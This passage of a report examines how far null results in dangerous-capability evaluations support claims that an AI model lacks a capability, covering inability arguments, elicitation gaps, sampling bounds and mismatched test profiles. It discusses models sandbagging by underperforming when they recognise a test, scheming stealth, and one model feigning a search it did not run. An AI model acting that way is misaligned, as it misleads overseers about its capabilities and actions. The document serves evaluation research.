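# How doubts about test coverage and elicitation should weaken claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

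## What it means to say a model lacks a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or designing a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes run their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that require extra precautions if a model succeeds at the dangerous tasks and treat failure as a reason to go ahead.

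A model's failure in an evaluation is harder to interpret than its success. An evaluation in which the model never succeeds at the dangerous tasks, or succeeds too rarely to matter, is a null result. Developers usually conclude from it that the model lacks the capability, which is an absence claim. The null result only shows what happened when particular people tried particular tasks for a few days or weeks, but the absence claim also covers other people, who may use methods and choose targets that the testers didn't think of. Inferring the absence claim from the null result therefore requires several extra premises, and the claim can be no more certain than those premises.

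### The four steps of an evaluation

Redwood Research's essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a process that produces an upper limit on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. This is a demanding standard for a test, and meeting it takes four steps.

The developer first specifies a risk metric, the quantity that ultimately matters. In the essay's example, this is the number of backdoors (hidden weaknesses) that a model would insert into a company's code during a deployment. Nobody can measure that directly without letting the harm happen, so the developer builds a proxy task, a safe or simplified task that stands in for the dangerous one. For the backdoors, researchers wrote programming problems in which the model had to try to plant a weakness while a monitor watched. In the next step, elicitation, testers use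 prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and computing effort to draw out the model's best performance. Finally, the developer uses the model's results on the proxy task to estimate the risk metric.

This report often uses the following invented example. A developer worries that a criminal group of five people, with moderate technical skill, three months and paid access to a new model, could use it to break into companies' systems and demand ransom. A threat scenario like this one specifies who would use the model, for what harm, and with what skills, tools and time. The risk metric is the share of the group's attempted break-ins that succeed with the model's help. The testers build proxy tasks in four task families, each covering one kind of attack. They make 300 attempts, and none succeed.

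| Task family (invented) | Attempts | Share of tests | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: finding flaws in web applications | 150 | 50% | 0 |
| B: exploiting known flaws in unpatched servers | 90 | 30% | 0 |
| C: spreading from one machine to others in a network | 54 | 18% | 0 |
| D: attacking industrial control systems | 6 | 2% | 0 |

The shares in the third column are the test profile. The attack profile is the corresponding set of shares among the real attempts that matter, and the testers can't infer it from their 300 attempts. The criminals may care a great deal about family D, on which the testers spent six attempts.

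### Three meanings of "cannot"

Suppose the developer now announces that the model lacks the capability to break into companies' systems. The announcement could mean three different things.

The claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability could mean that no method could ever draw the capability out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example of this absolute reading, that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". No test can establish such a claim, because it covers every prompt, tool and round of further training, including those nobody has invented yet. The claim may also lack a definite meaning, because training can put a skill into a model as well as bring one out. Redwood Research's essay suggests that even GPT-2, an early and weak language model, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever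 the date 2024 appears in its prompt. If "modified" includes retraining, it is hard to think of many capabilities that a large model lacks.

On the rate reading, the announcement means that the model's success rate is below a stated level, say 1% per attempt, on tasks of a stated kind under stated conditions. The 300 failures are direct evidence for this claim, and a sampling bound (the upper confidence limit on a success rate when the only uncertainty is the limited number of tests) measures how strong that evidence is. But the claim covers only tasks of the stated kind. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that a model which answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but that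 real-world tasks do not come from standard sets.

The attacker reading of a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is that a specified kind of attacker with stated resources could not obtain that capability. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines a dangerous capability as the ability to advance a black-box adversary, who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, along a path to misuse. The EU's code of practice for AI takes a similar approach by requiring signatories to use elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Testers can check this kind of claim by comparing the labour and skill of their red team (people who play the attacker) with those of the attackers in question. Redwood Research imagines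 a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably be more skilled.

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability are most useful when they specify both the attacker and the success rate. For example, an evaluator might claim that a particular group, with a given level of access and a given amount of time, would succeed in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, and evidence can count for or against that claim.

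Under any of these definitions, a success is easier to interpret than a failure. If the model breaks into a test machine, the testers know that at least one method works. If it fails, they have ruled out only the methods they tried. A success can still mislead, because the model may have memorised the answer or the test may be easier than the real task. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, warns that cheap benchmarks can suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests do not confirm. But testers can rerun a success and examine how it happened, whereas rerunning a failure does not test the methods they left out.

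*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalises the asymmetry by representing a model by the distinctions it can draw between inputs. A model that draws fine distinctions can always answer as though it drew coarser ones. But a model that cannot tell two inputs apart must answer both alike, and an evaluator who can tell them apart will notice once both have come up. Tests of behaviour can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but they can establish a maximum only if the evaluator assumes that the model cooperates. The theorems concern telling inputs apart, which a task may require but which is not enough to perform it, so they do not directly measure a model's hacking skill.

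### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. An inability argument is all or part of a safety case, and it holds that the model is safe because it cannot cause the harm. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines the aim strictly, as showing that the model could not perform the dangerous action even if it had the motive and nothing stood in its way. Developers seldom write the argument out. Anyone who uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe is making it implicitly, as the UK government's AI Security Institute points out in its *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*. For a null result, the full argument has five premises.

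1. The testers made enough attempts that a success rate high enough to matter would probably have shown itself.
2. The tasks match the mix of threats, so that the test profile resembles the attack profile and no important kind of attack is missing.
3. Failing the proxy task predicts failing the real task.
4. The testers' elicitation was as good as an attacker's would be.
5. The model did not hide its ability.

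If all five hold, the attackers in the threat scenario could not obtain the capability at a rate that matters.

Premises 2 to 5 are linking assumptions, which connect test results to real threats. The 300 failures in the invented example are evidence only about premise 1. Running 3,000 more attempts with the same tasks and prompts would make the sampling bound much smaller, but the linking assumptions would remain just as doubtful. When premise 4 fails, the difference between the performance testers obtained and what a determined user could obtain is called the elicitation gap. Premise 5 fails when the model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, which is called sandbagging.

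Premise 3 is harder to meet than it looks, because many inability arguments are indirect. Testers show that the model lacks a skill they believe the dangerous action requires, and the inference fails if the harm can be done without that skill. Google DeepMind, for example, argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend), because this would require both basic awareness of its own situation and stealth at the level of the best humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes two counterexamples from ordinary business. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012. Access to a privileged system and the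 failure of routine controls made both possible without any stealth.

The same reviewers found that the test evidence moderately supports the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supports the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. Both grades concern the same null result, so the drop from moderate to weak reflects the reviewers' qualitative judgement of how much the linking assumptions weaken the second claim.

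### Where the premises enter a safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest public account of an inability argument for misuse and applies it to cyberattacks. It was written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the UK institute. The template breaks the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. It also lists defeaters, which are ways the argument could fail.

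The template begins with threat scenarios. In the main one, the model lifts a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. The template then moves to proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden string. The developer sets pass marks by measuring how people of different skill levels do on the same exercises. Testers then run the model alone, with some human oversight, or in an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who do not. The last set of claims is about whether the testers elicited enough of the model's capability.

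| Premise | Where it enters the template |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Enough attempts | No claim of its own; nearest is C7.1, the reported result |
| 2. Tasks match the threats | C3.x, that the choice of threat scenarios is justified |
| 3. Proxy failure predicts real failure | C4.x and C5.1, that the proxy tasks are adequate; C5.2, that the pass marks are |
| 4. Elicitation as good as an attacker's | C7.x, no under-elicitation; C8.1, no ordinary lack of effort |
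| 5. No hiding | C8.2, no sandbagging |

The gap in the first row is a little surprising because the number of attempts is the easiest of the five to report. Goemans and colleagues do list "How many evaluation setups are enough?" among their open questions.

Under the template, developers need only test the threat scenarios that require the least sophisticated capabilities to support premise 2, because a model that cannot manage these is unlikely to manage harder ones. If that is right, the exact attack profile hardly matters. But scenarios are ranked by difficulty based on experience with human attackers, and some tasks that are hard for people may be easy for a model. The invented testers would therefore need some evidence that industrial systems are difficult for the model before they could use that difficulty to excuse making only six attempts on family D.

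Premise 4 reflects the attacker reading most clearly, because how hard a developer must try to elicit a capability depends on the attacker in the scenario. Modest effort is enough for unskilled attackers, while sophisticated ones call for state-of-the-art methods, including fine-tuning. Even these methods leave room for doubt, because a nation state may have private data, such as an unpublished collection of software vulnerabilities, that would let it fine-tune the model better than the testers could.

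The treatment of premise 5 is now dated. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues judged that the models of the day were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. By August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a reworking of the DeepMind case, listed as an open objection that a model aware of its situation could recognise a test and change its behaviour. It rated that objection as high in severity for the inability part of the argument. It also noted that many of its objections would be fatal to an inability argument on its own, and were less damaging in the reworked case only because that case relies on safeguards and control of the model instead.

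The template treats each claim as simply true or false, and its authors suggest that attaching probabilities would be an improvement.

### Whether evaluations can set an upper limit

Developers should at least state the premises their claims depend on. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulation to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For existing models, the main assumptions are that evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that the proxy tasks are valid and that elicitation was adequate. These are premises 2, 3 and 4, with sandbagging included under elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart hold that if a developer cannot justify the assumptions, nobody should infer anything about the model beyond the specific tests, and a regulator could halt development.

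Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot set an upper limit on capability, because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited a capability as well as possible. Their best example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools around it), it exploited 71% on a single try and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who took the 5% as a ceiling would have been wrong by a factor of 14, even without the retries. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may learn a missing skill from material in its prompt, so a model that is weak at each component of an attack may still be able to carry out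 the whole attack.

This argument seems decisive against the absolute reading but is much weaker against the attacker reading. The paper itself concedes that, for misuse, evaluators need only consider what humans can elicit, not the model's full potential. Evaluators who can elicit more than the attackers can therefore set a limit that holds for those attackers. Evaluators often have real advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune it, neither of which the five criminals have. Where evaluators fall short of the attacker in some respect, NIST's draft recommends compensating by making the red team's job easier, for instance by giving it more access to the model or splitting a complex task into parts. It also recommends proxy tasks at least as easy as the real harm, which helps with premise 3.

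The reply holds only if the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay secret, since anyone who steals or downloads them can fine-tune as freely as the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluators can match a nation state, and think it extremely likely that the 2024 evaluations missed important threats and failed to draw out the models' full capabilities. The limit also goes out of date, because prompting and scaffolding methods improve after release. In its essay, Redwood Research accepts that no developer can assemble a red team that stands in for the whole machine-learning research community. It proposes treating each result as valid for a limited period and rerunning the tests as methods advance.

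Naming the attacker does not support premise 5. Sandbagging can still matter where the only concern is misuse, though Goemans and colleagues regard it as less relevant there. A model that underperforms only when it recognises a test could fail for the red team and then work well for the criminals, whose request is not a test. On Mahran's results, an evaluator who looks only at behaviour cannot detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one, however hard they try to elicit its capabilities.

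Even where the conditions hold, an inability argument is most convincing for a model that is far from dangerous. The AI Security Institute considers its template good enough for systems of sufficiently low capability, but says confidence should fall as results approach the level that would call for stronger safeguards. Near that level, a small error in the pass mark or a modest elicitation gap is enough to make the claim of inability false.

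## What zero successes prove when the tests are taken at face value

Suppose for now that all the linking assumptions hold. The 300 attempts in the invented example then resemble the criminals' attempts in every way that matters, and only luck can mislead the testers. A model that succeeds once in every 200 attempts would still fail all 300 about 22% of the time, so the testers can't infer that the success rate is zero. They can only rule out rates so high that 300 straight failures would have been very unlikely.

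### The exact bound and the rule of three

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers choose an error level α, usually 5%, and find the success rate at which a clean run would have exactly that probability. Solving (1 − p)^n = α for p gives the sampling bound:

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 300 attempts and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.99%. A model with a higher success rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such evaluations. The 95% describes how often, over many evaluations, the method gives a bound at or above the true success rate, not the probability that this model's rate is below 0.99%. That probability also depends on what the testers believed beforehand.

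The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the 95% bound is roughly 3/n, or 1% here. Thirty attempts without a success give a bound of about 10%, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on how to interpret trials in which nothing goes wrong.

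When AI evaluations include error bars at all, they usually calculate them with a formula that fails when a model has zero successes. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, and it estimates the spread from the observed success rate. With zero successes, the estimated spread is zero, so the error bar vanishes and the result looks certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the formula can also be inaccurate at other success rates. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

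Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally plausible before the test. For 300 failures, the uniform prior also gives an upper limit of 0.99%. But a Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that puts more weight on rates near zero, gives about 0.64%. Anyone who reports a Bayesian figure for a null result should therefore name the prior.

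### How low the rate needs to be

A bound of 1% per attempt still allows a high chance of success over many attempts. At 1% per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the criminals need only one break-in to collect a ransom, the 300 failures are compatible with a better than even chance that they succeed within 100 attempts. The tolerable rate depends on the threat scenario, in particular on how many attempts the attackers can make, what they lose when an attempt fails and how much harm one success would do.

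If a developer wants the chance of any success in an attacker's 100 attempts to stay below 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be below 0.051%. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need 5,841 attempts, all of them failed. This standard requires about 58 failed test attempts for every attempt the attacker will make, which is feasible if each attempt takes the attacker a week of work but not if the attacker can run thousands overnight.

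The 63% figure also depends on the attacker's attempts being independent. If a 1% success rate means that the model can always break into one company in a hundred and never into the others, trying the same company again gains nothing, and the attacker would have to try many companies.

### Testing the rate against a threshold

Once the scenario sets a tolerable rate, the testers can test whether the model's true rate is below it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The starting hypothesis is that the model's true success rate is at or above a safety threshold p₀, and the testers reject it only if a model at p₀ would be unlikely to produce so few successes. With zero successes, the condition is (1 − p₀)^n ≤ α. For a threshold of 1% and α = 0.05, that takes 299 attempts, so the testers in the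 scenario pass with their 300. They would have failed with a single success, because a model with a true rate of exactly 1% has about a 20% chance of producing at most one success in 300 attempts.

The power of such a test is the probability that a model passes when its true rate is below the threshold. With 300 attempts and a 1% threshold, a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. Low power here mostly hurts the developer, whose model can fail the test even though its rate is below the threshold.

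The more worrying case for everyone else is a sample so small that no result could justify the claim. If the threshold were 0.1%, a model exactly at the threshold would have a 74% chance of failing all 300 attempts, so even 300 failures could not rule out a success rate that high. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting negative capability findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. Those evaluations had too few trials to support the claims, but the models may still have lacked the capability.

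Testers who get one success in 299 attempts may also want to continue to 473, the number at which a model with one success would pass a test whose length was fixed in advance. A model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would then pass at one stage or the other 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which concerns assisted and automated driving, calls this optional stopping and considers sequential testing as a replacement.

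The best-known sequential method is Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Testers pick two success rates to compare, say a dangerous 1% and an acceptable 0.1%. After every attempt, they divide the probability of the results so far under the acceptable rate by their probability under the dangerous rate. Each failure multiplies this ratio by about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. Testers stop when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit, which they set in advance to control the risks of mistaking a dangerous rate for an acceptable one and the reverse.

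Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. A developer shouldn't expect to need fewer than 299 clean attempts, though. A model with a 1% success rate fails 298 times in a row slightly more than 5% of the time, so stopping earlier would break the guarantee. The reduction must be relative to larger fixed tests that allow an occasional success.

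Testing several capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If ten capabilities all sit exactly at the threshold and the testers examine each at the 5% level, that chance is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of capabilities. At 0.5% each, 300 failures give a bound of 1.75%, and it takes 528 to get below 1%. Simes's method, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt, compares the ranked results with a rising series of cut-offs. It is less strict but needs assumptions about how the tests depend on one another. A developer who claims only that all ten capabilities are absent, and withholds the claim if any test fails to rule out its capability, needs no correction, because any dangerous capability would still have at most a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared by its own test.

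OpenAI researchers applied this kind of correction to misbehaviour instead of capability in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They preregistered the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5.4 at a rate of roughly 0.003% or more. They sampled about 700,000 items, allowed for up to ten new types and set the overall error rate at 5%, which gave an exact threshold of 0.00286%. The audit found no new type.

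That threshold assumes that the audit catches every type that appears at least ten times. Requiring ten appearances instead of one already makes the threshold almost four times higher. To support the assumption, Williams and colleagues report that their audit method would have caught one earlier misbehaviour, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

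### Why a null result means less for rarer harms

The sampling bound shows which rates fit the results, but a decision-maker also wants to know how far the results should change their mind. Kaur answers this with a likelihood ratio. Take two hypotheses, that the success rate is at a worrying level p₁ or that it is at a lower, acceptable level p₂. The ratio compares how probable n failures are under each:

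Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds of the worrying rate by Λ gives the new odds. A ratio close to 1 is therefore hardly any evidence.

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the worrying one. For the 300 invented attempts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.22, so someone who began at even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of 18%. With rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, Λ is 0.985, and the same person moves from 50% to 49.6%. A clean run is almost certain at either of the lower rates, so it can't help much in telling them apart. The number of attempts needed grows in proportion as the harm gets rarer:

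| What the clean run should achieve | Worrying rate of 1% | Worrying rate of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halve the odds of the worrying rate | 138 attempts | 13,862 attempts |
| Have under 5% probability at the worrying rate | 299 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 92,097 |

The evidence needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start even, Kaur calculates that the evidence must cut those odds a hundredfold. Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent attempts, a run with no successes cannot halve the odds if the worrying success rate is below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, Kaur wants developers to stop asking for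 bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

These figures depend heavily on comparing each rate with half of itself. For a claim that the capability is absent, it may be more natural to compare each rate with a model that never succeeds. With that comparison, 300 failures cut the odds of a 1% rate by a factor of 20 instead of 4.5, but they cut the odds of a 0.01% rate by only 3%, so the problem with rare harms remains.

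Kaur also argues that critics underrate clean results. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, a run with no harmful outputs is 1.4 times as strong as evidence, measured in bits, as a run with one. A model at 1% should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing just one also favours a rate below 1%.

Kaur then calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect that one model's harm rate is half another's. The suites included AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models comply with harmful requests. At an assumed harm rate of 1%, power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100. AdvBench had 22.6% and HarmBench 18.7%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

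Seven of the eight suites are large enough to put a 1% limit on one model's rate, but comparing two models is harder. The suites also measure different things. For example, XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much. The calculation assumes the same harm rates for all eight suites, so it compares their sample sizes and doesn't rank them by quality.

### Related tasks and repeated attempts

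The analysis so far treats 300 attempts as 300 independent pieces of evidence. But the testers might write 30 tasks and make ten attempts at each, or write ten variants of each of 30 templates. Attempts within a group tend to succeed or fail together, so the tenth failure on a task adds less evidence than the first.

The usual correction divides the number of attempts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, which leaves roughly 158 effective attempts and raises the bound from 0.99% to about 1.9%.

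Kaur cautions that this is only a rough guide. The design effect describes how grouping inflates the variance of an average, and the same adjustment may not give the right probability of seeing no successes. A beta-binomial model handles the problem more directly by giving each group its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. In the invented example, this model gives a bound of 1.4%, so the design-effect adjustment is somewhat too pessimistic there.

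| Correlation within groups | Effective attempts | Bound using effective attempts | Bound using a beta-binomial model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The correlation between results in the same group matters more than the choice of formula, but testers can't estimate it from a null result. When every attempt fails, results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups. Testers would have to estimate the correlation from other evidence, perhaps partial progress on the tasks or the results of a stronger model that sometimes succeeds at them. Standard errors adjusted for grouping don't help, since they are also zero when every result is the same. In simulations of grouped questions by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave reliable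 intervals at every sample size.

Rerunning the same tasks is an easy way to make a sample look large. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) illustrates this with 20 tasks and up to 100 runs of each. If analysts treat every run as a new task, the standard error keeps shrinking as runs accumulate. Grouping the runs by task preserves the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks, which more runs cannot remove.

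Adaptive red-teaming is an extreme case. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. If the 300 hypothetical attempts came from five experts working this way, the testers would have five trials, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate per campaign would be 45%. Each campaign may be a far more searching test than one fixed prompt, but its value depends on the expert's skill, which the prompt count doesn't measure.

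Recent work builds the grouping into the analysis. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of beta distributions to estimate Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from only a few attempts per task. Pass@k is close to what matters for an attacker who can retry. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical model, in which responses belong to items, items to tasks and tasks to broader domains, and has testers stop once the estimate is precise enough. With a hierarchical model, the estimate for one group can draw on results from others. When no group contains a success, however, the estimate depends heavily on the analysts' assumptions about how much the groups differ.

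### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

Counting failures becomes impractical at very low rates. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, Williams and colleagues note, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the point that, because people use language models so much, events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release. Several groups have therefore tried to get more information out of each test.

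A model that fails a task once may still have a small chance of succeeding at it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave one answer to each, with no randomness in its word choice. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Some of those may be mistakes by the automated judge, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag most requests at least once. The models had also been trained to refuse such requests, so the result concerns refusal more than skill.

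Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing most of the 10,000 samples. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack, and it works poorly if the altered model rarely gives the kinds of harmful answer that the original would. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar idea to the inputs, concentrating on questions where failures are likely, and measures error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%.

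Extrapolation can also predict behaviour that never appeared in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with the probability that each prompt draws out the behaviour, which can be above zero even when every sampled answer was a refusal. They take the ten highest probabilities in a test set of up to 1,000 prompts, transform them to a scale on which extreme values should fall along a straight line, and extend the line to predict the highest probability among many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

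That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a safety decision. In their tests of the most dangerous single prompt, 34% of forecasts were too low, which would make a model look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, and assumed that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt. The method is also easiest to use when researchers can read the probability of a particular short answer directly from the model. They can't do this for a break-in that takes hundreds of steps, so the invented testers would need a graded measure of partial progress before they could extrapolate.

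Another approach, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, is to split a rare event into stages of increasing severity. If a tenth of prompts reach the first stage, a tenth of those reach the second and a tenth of those reach the third, the overall probability is 1 in 1,000, and researchers can estimate it without waiting for the full event to occur by chance. Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But the estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

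### What the bound takes for granted

These methods all rely on some link between the prompts or tasks in the test and those that come later. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study when such a link can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They find that when the tasks come from several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a measure of how widely those environments differ. Kaur points out that a clean result on one distribution of prompts places no upper limit on the rate under another unless an assumption links the two.

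The formula for the sampling bound, 1 − α^(1/n), contains only the number of attempts (n) and the error level (α), so it treats that linking assumption and all the others as certain. Another 3,000 failures would lower the hypothetical testers' bound from 0.99% to 0.09% even if their prompts were poor.

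## When the test tasks do not match the mix of real threats

The sampling bound of 0.99% holds only if the criminals' mix of attacks matches the test's, which was 50% web applications (A), 30% unpatched servers (B), 18% movement within a network (C) and 2% industrial control systems (D). If a fifth of real attacks target industrial control systems, the test's evidence about that fifth is six failed attempts.

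### A bound for mismatched profiles

Nuclear engineers face the same problem. A reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down after many kinds of incident, some common and some very rare, and engineers test its software on simulated incidents. They ran 5,000 at Sizewell B in Britain. The usual formula for calculating a failure rate from tests with no failures assumes that the simulated incidents come in the same proportions as real ones. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) works out what engineers can claim when the proportions differ. The same mathematics applies to a dangerous-capability evaluation, with a success by the model taking the place of a failure of the protection system.

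Let family i have n_i attempts, an unknown success rate p_i and a share w_i of real attacks. The calculation has four steps.

1. Write down the probability that every attempt fails, which is the product of (1 − p_i)^(n_i) over all the families.
2. Keep every combination of success rates that gives a clean run a probability of at least α, here 5%. The results don't rule these combinations out.
3. For each combination, work out the success rate in real attacks, which is the sum of w_i × p_i.
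4. Take the largest value as the bound.

A computer can do this directly, but an approximation makes it easier to see what drives the answer. Bishop and Povyakalo replace (1 − p)^n with e^(−np), which is never smaller. This keeps a few extra combinations, so any error is on the cautious side. The condition in step 2 then becomes:

sum of n_i × p_i ≤ ln(1/α)

The left side is the number of successes the testers should have expected, and at 95% confidence the right side is about 3. The results are therefore compatible with any set of success rates under which the testers would have expected no more than about three successes. In the worst case, all three belong to the family where they imply the most real-world success, which is the one with the largest w_i/n_i:

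bound ≈ (largest w_i / n_i) × ln(1/α)

The bound reduces to the rule of three when the tested and real profiles match, and otherwise is multiplied by the largest ratio of real share to tested share. This approximation works if the family with the largest ratio has at least three attempts, but it overstates the bound when that family has only a few. When a single family determines the bound, the exact value is w × (1 − α^(1/n)), where w is that family's real share and n is its number of attempts.

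Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests without a failure, divided into five classes, the smallest of which has only six tests. If real demand has the same mix as the tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.1%. They then move ten percentage points of real demand from the largest class to the smallest, whose share rises from 0.2% to 10.2%. Because that share is now 51 times its share of the tests, the approximate bound rises to 5.1%. The exact bound is 4.0%, or 40 times the original, although the number of tests and their results are the same.

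A fairly small number of extra tests in the thinly tested class can correct for a shift towards it. Bishop and Povyakalo add 300 there, which is 10% of the original 3,000, to match the ten percentage points that might have moved. If the ten points do go to that class, the bound returns to about 0.1%, but if they go to another class, it can still reach 2.3 times its original value. To guard against a ten-point shift into any class, the engineers need 300 extra tests in each of the five classes. That adds 1,500 tests, half the original number.

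### Thin and missing families in the worked example

Suppose family D makes up 20% of the criminals' attacks and the other three families keep their relative sizes. D's real share is then ten times its tested share, so the simple bound is about 10%. A model that broke into industrial systems 39.3% of the time would still fail six times in a row in one evaluation out of 20. Multiplying that rate by D's 20% share gives the exact bound, 7.9%.

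Bishop and Povyakalo describe the loss as a fall in the number of relevant tests. Dividing the 300 tests by the ratio of ten leaves 30. All six attempts on D count and make up a fifth of those 30, but most of the attempts on the other families add no support to the claim.

The testers can recover almost all of the lost confidence by concentrating on D:

| Attempts on family D, all failed | Attempts in total | Exact bound if D is 20% of attacks |
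| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 300 | 7.9% |
| 20 | 314 | 2.8% |
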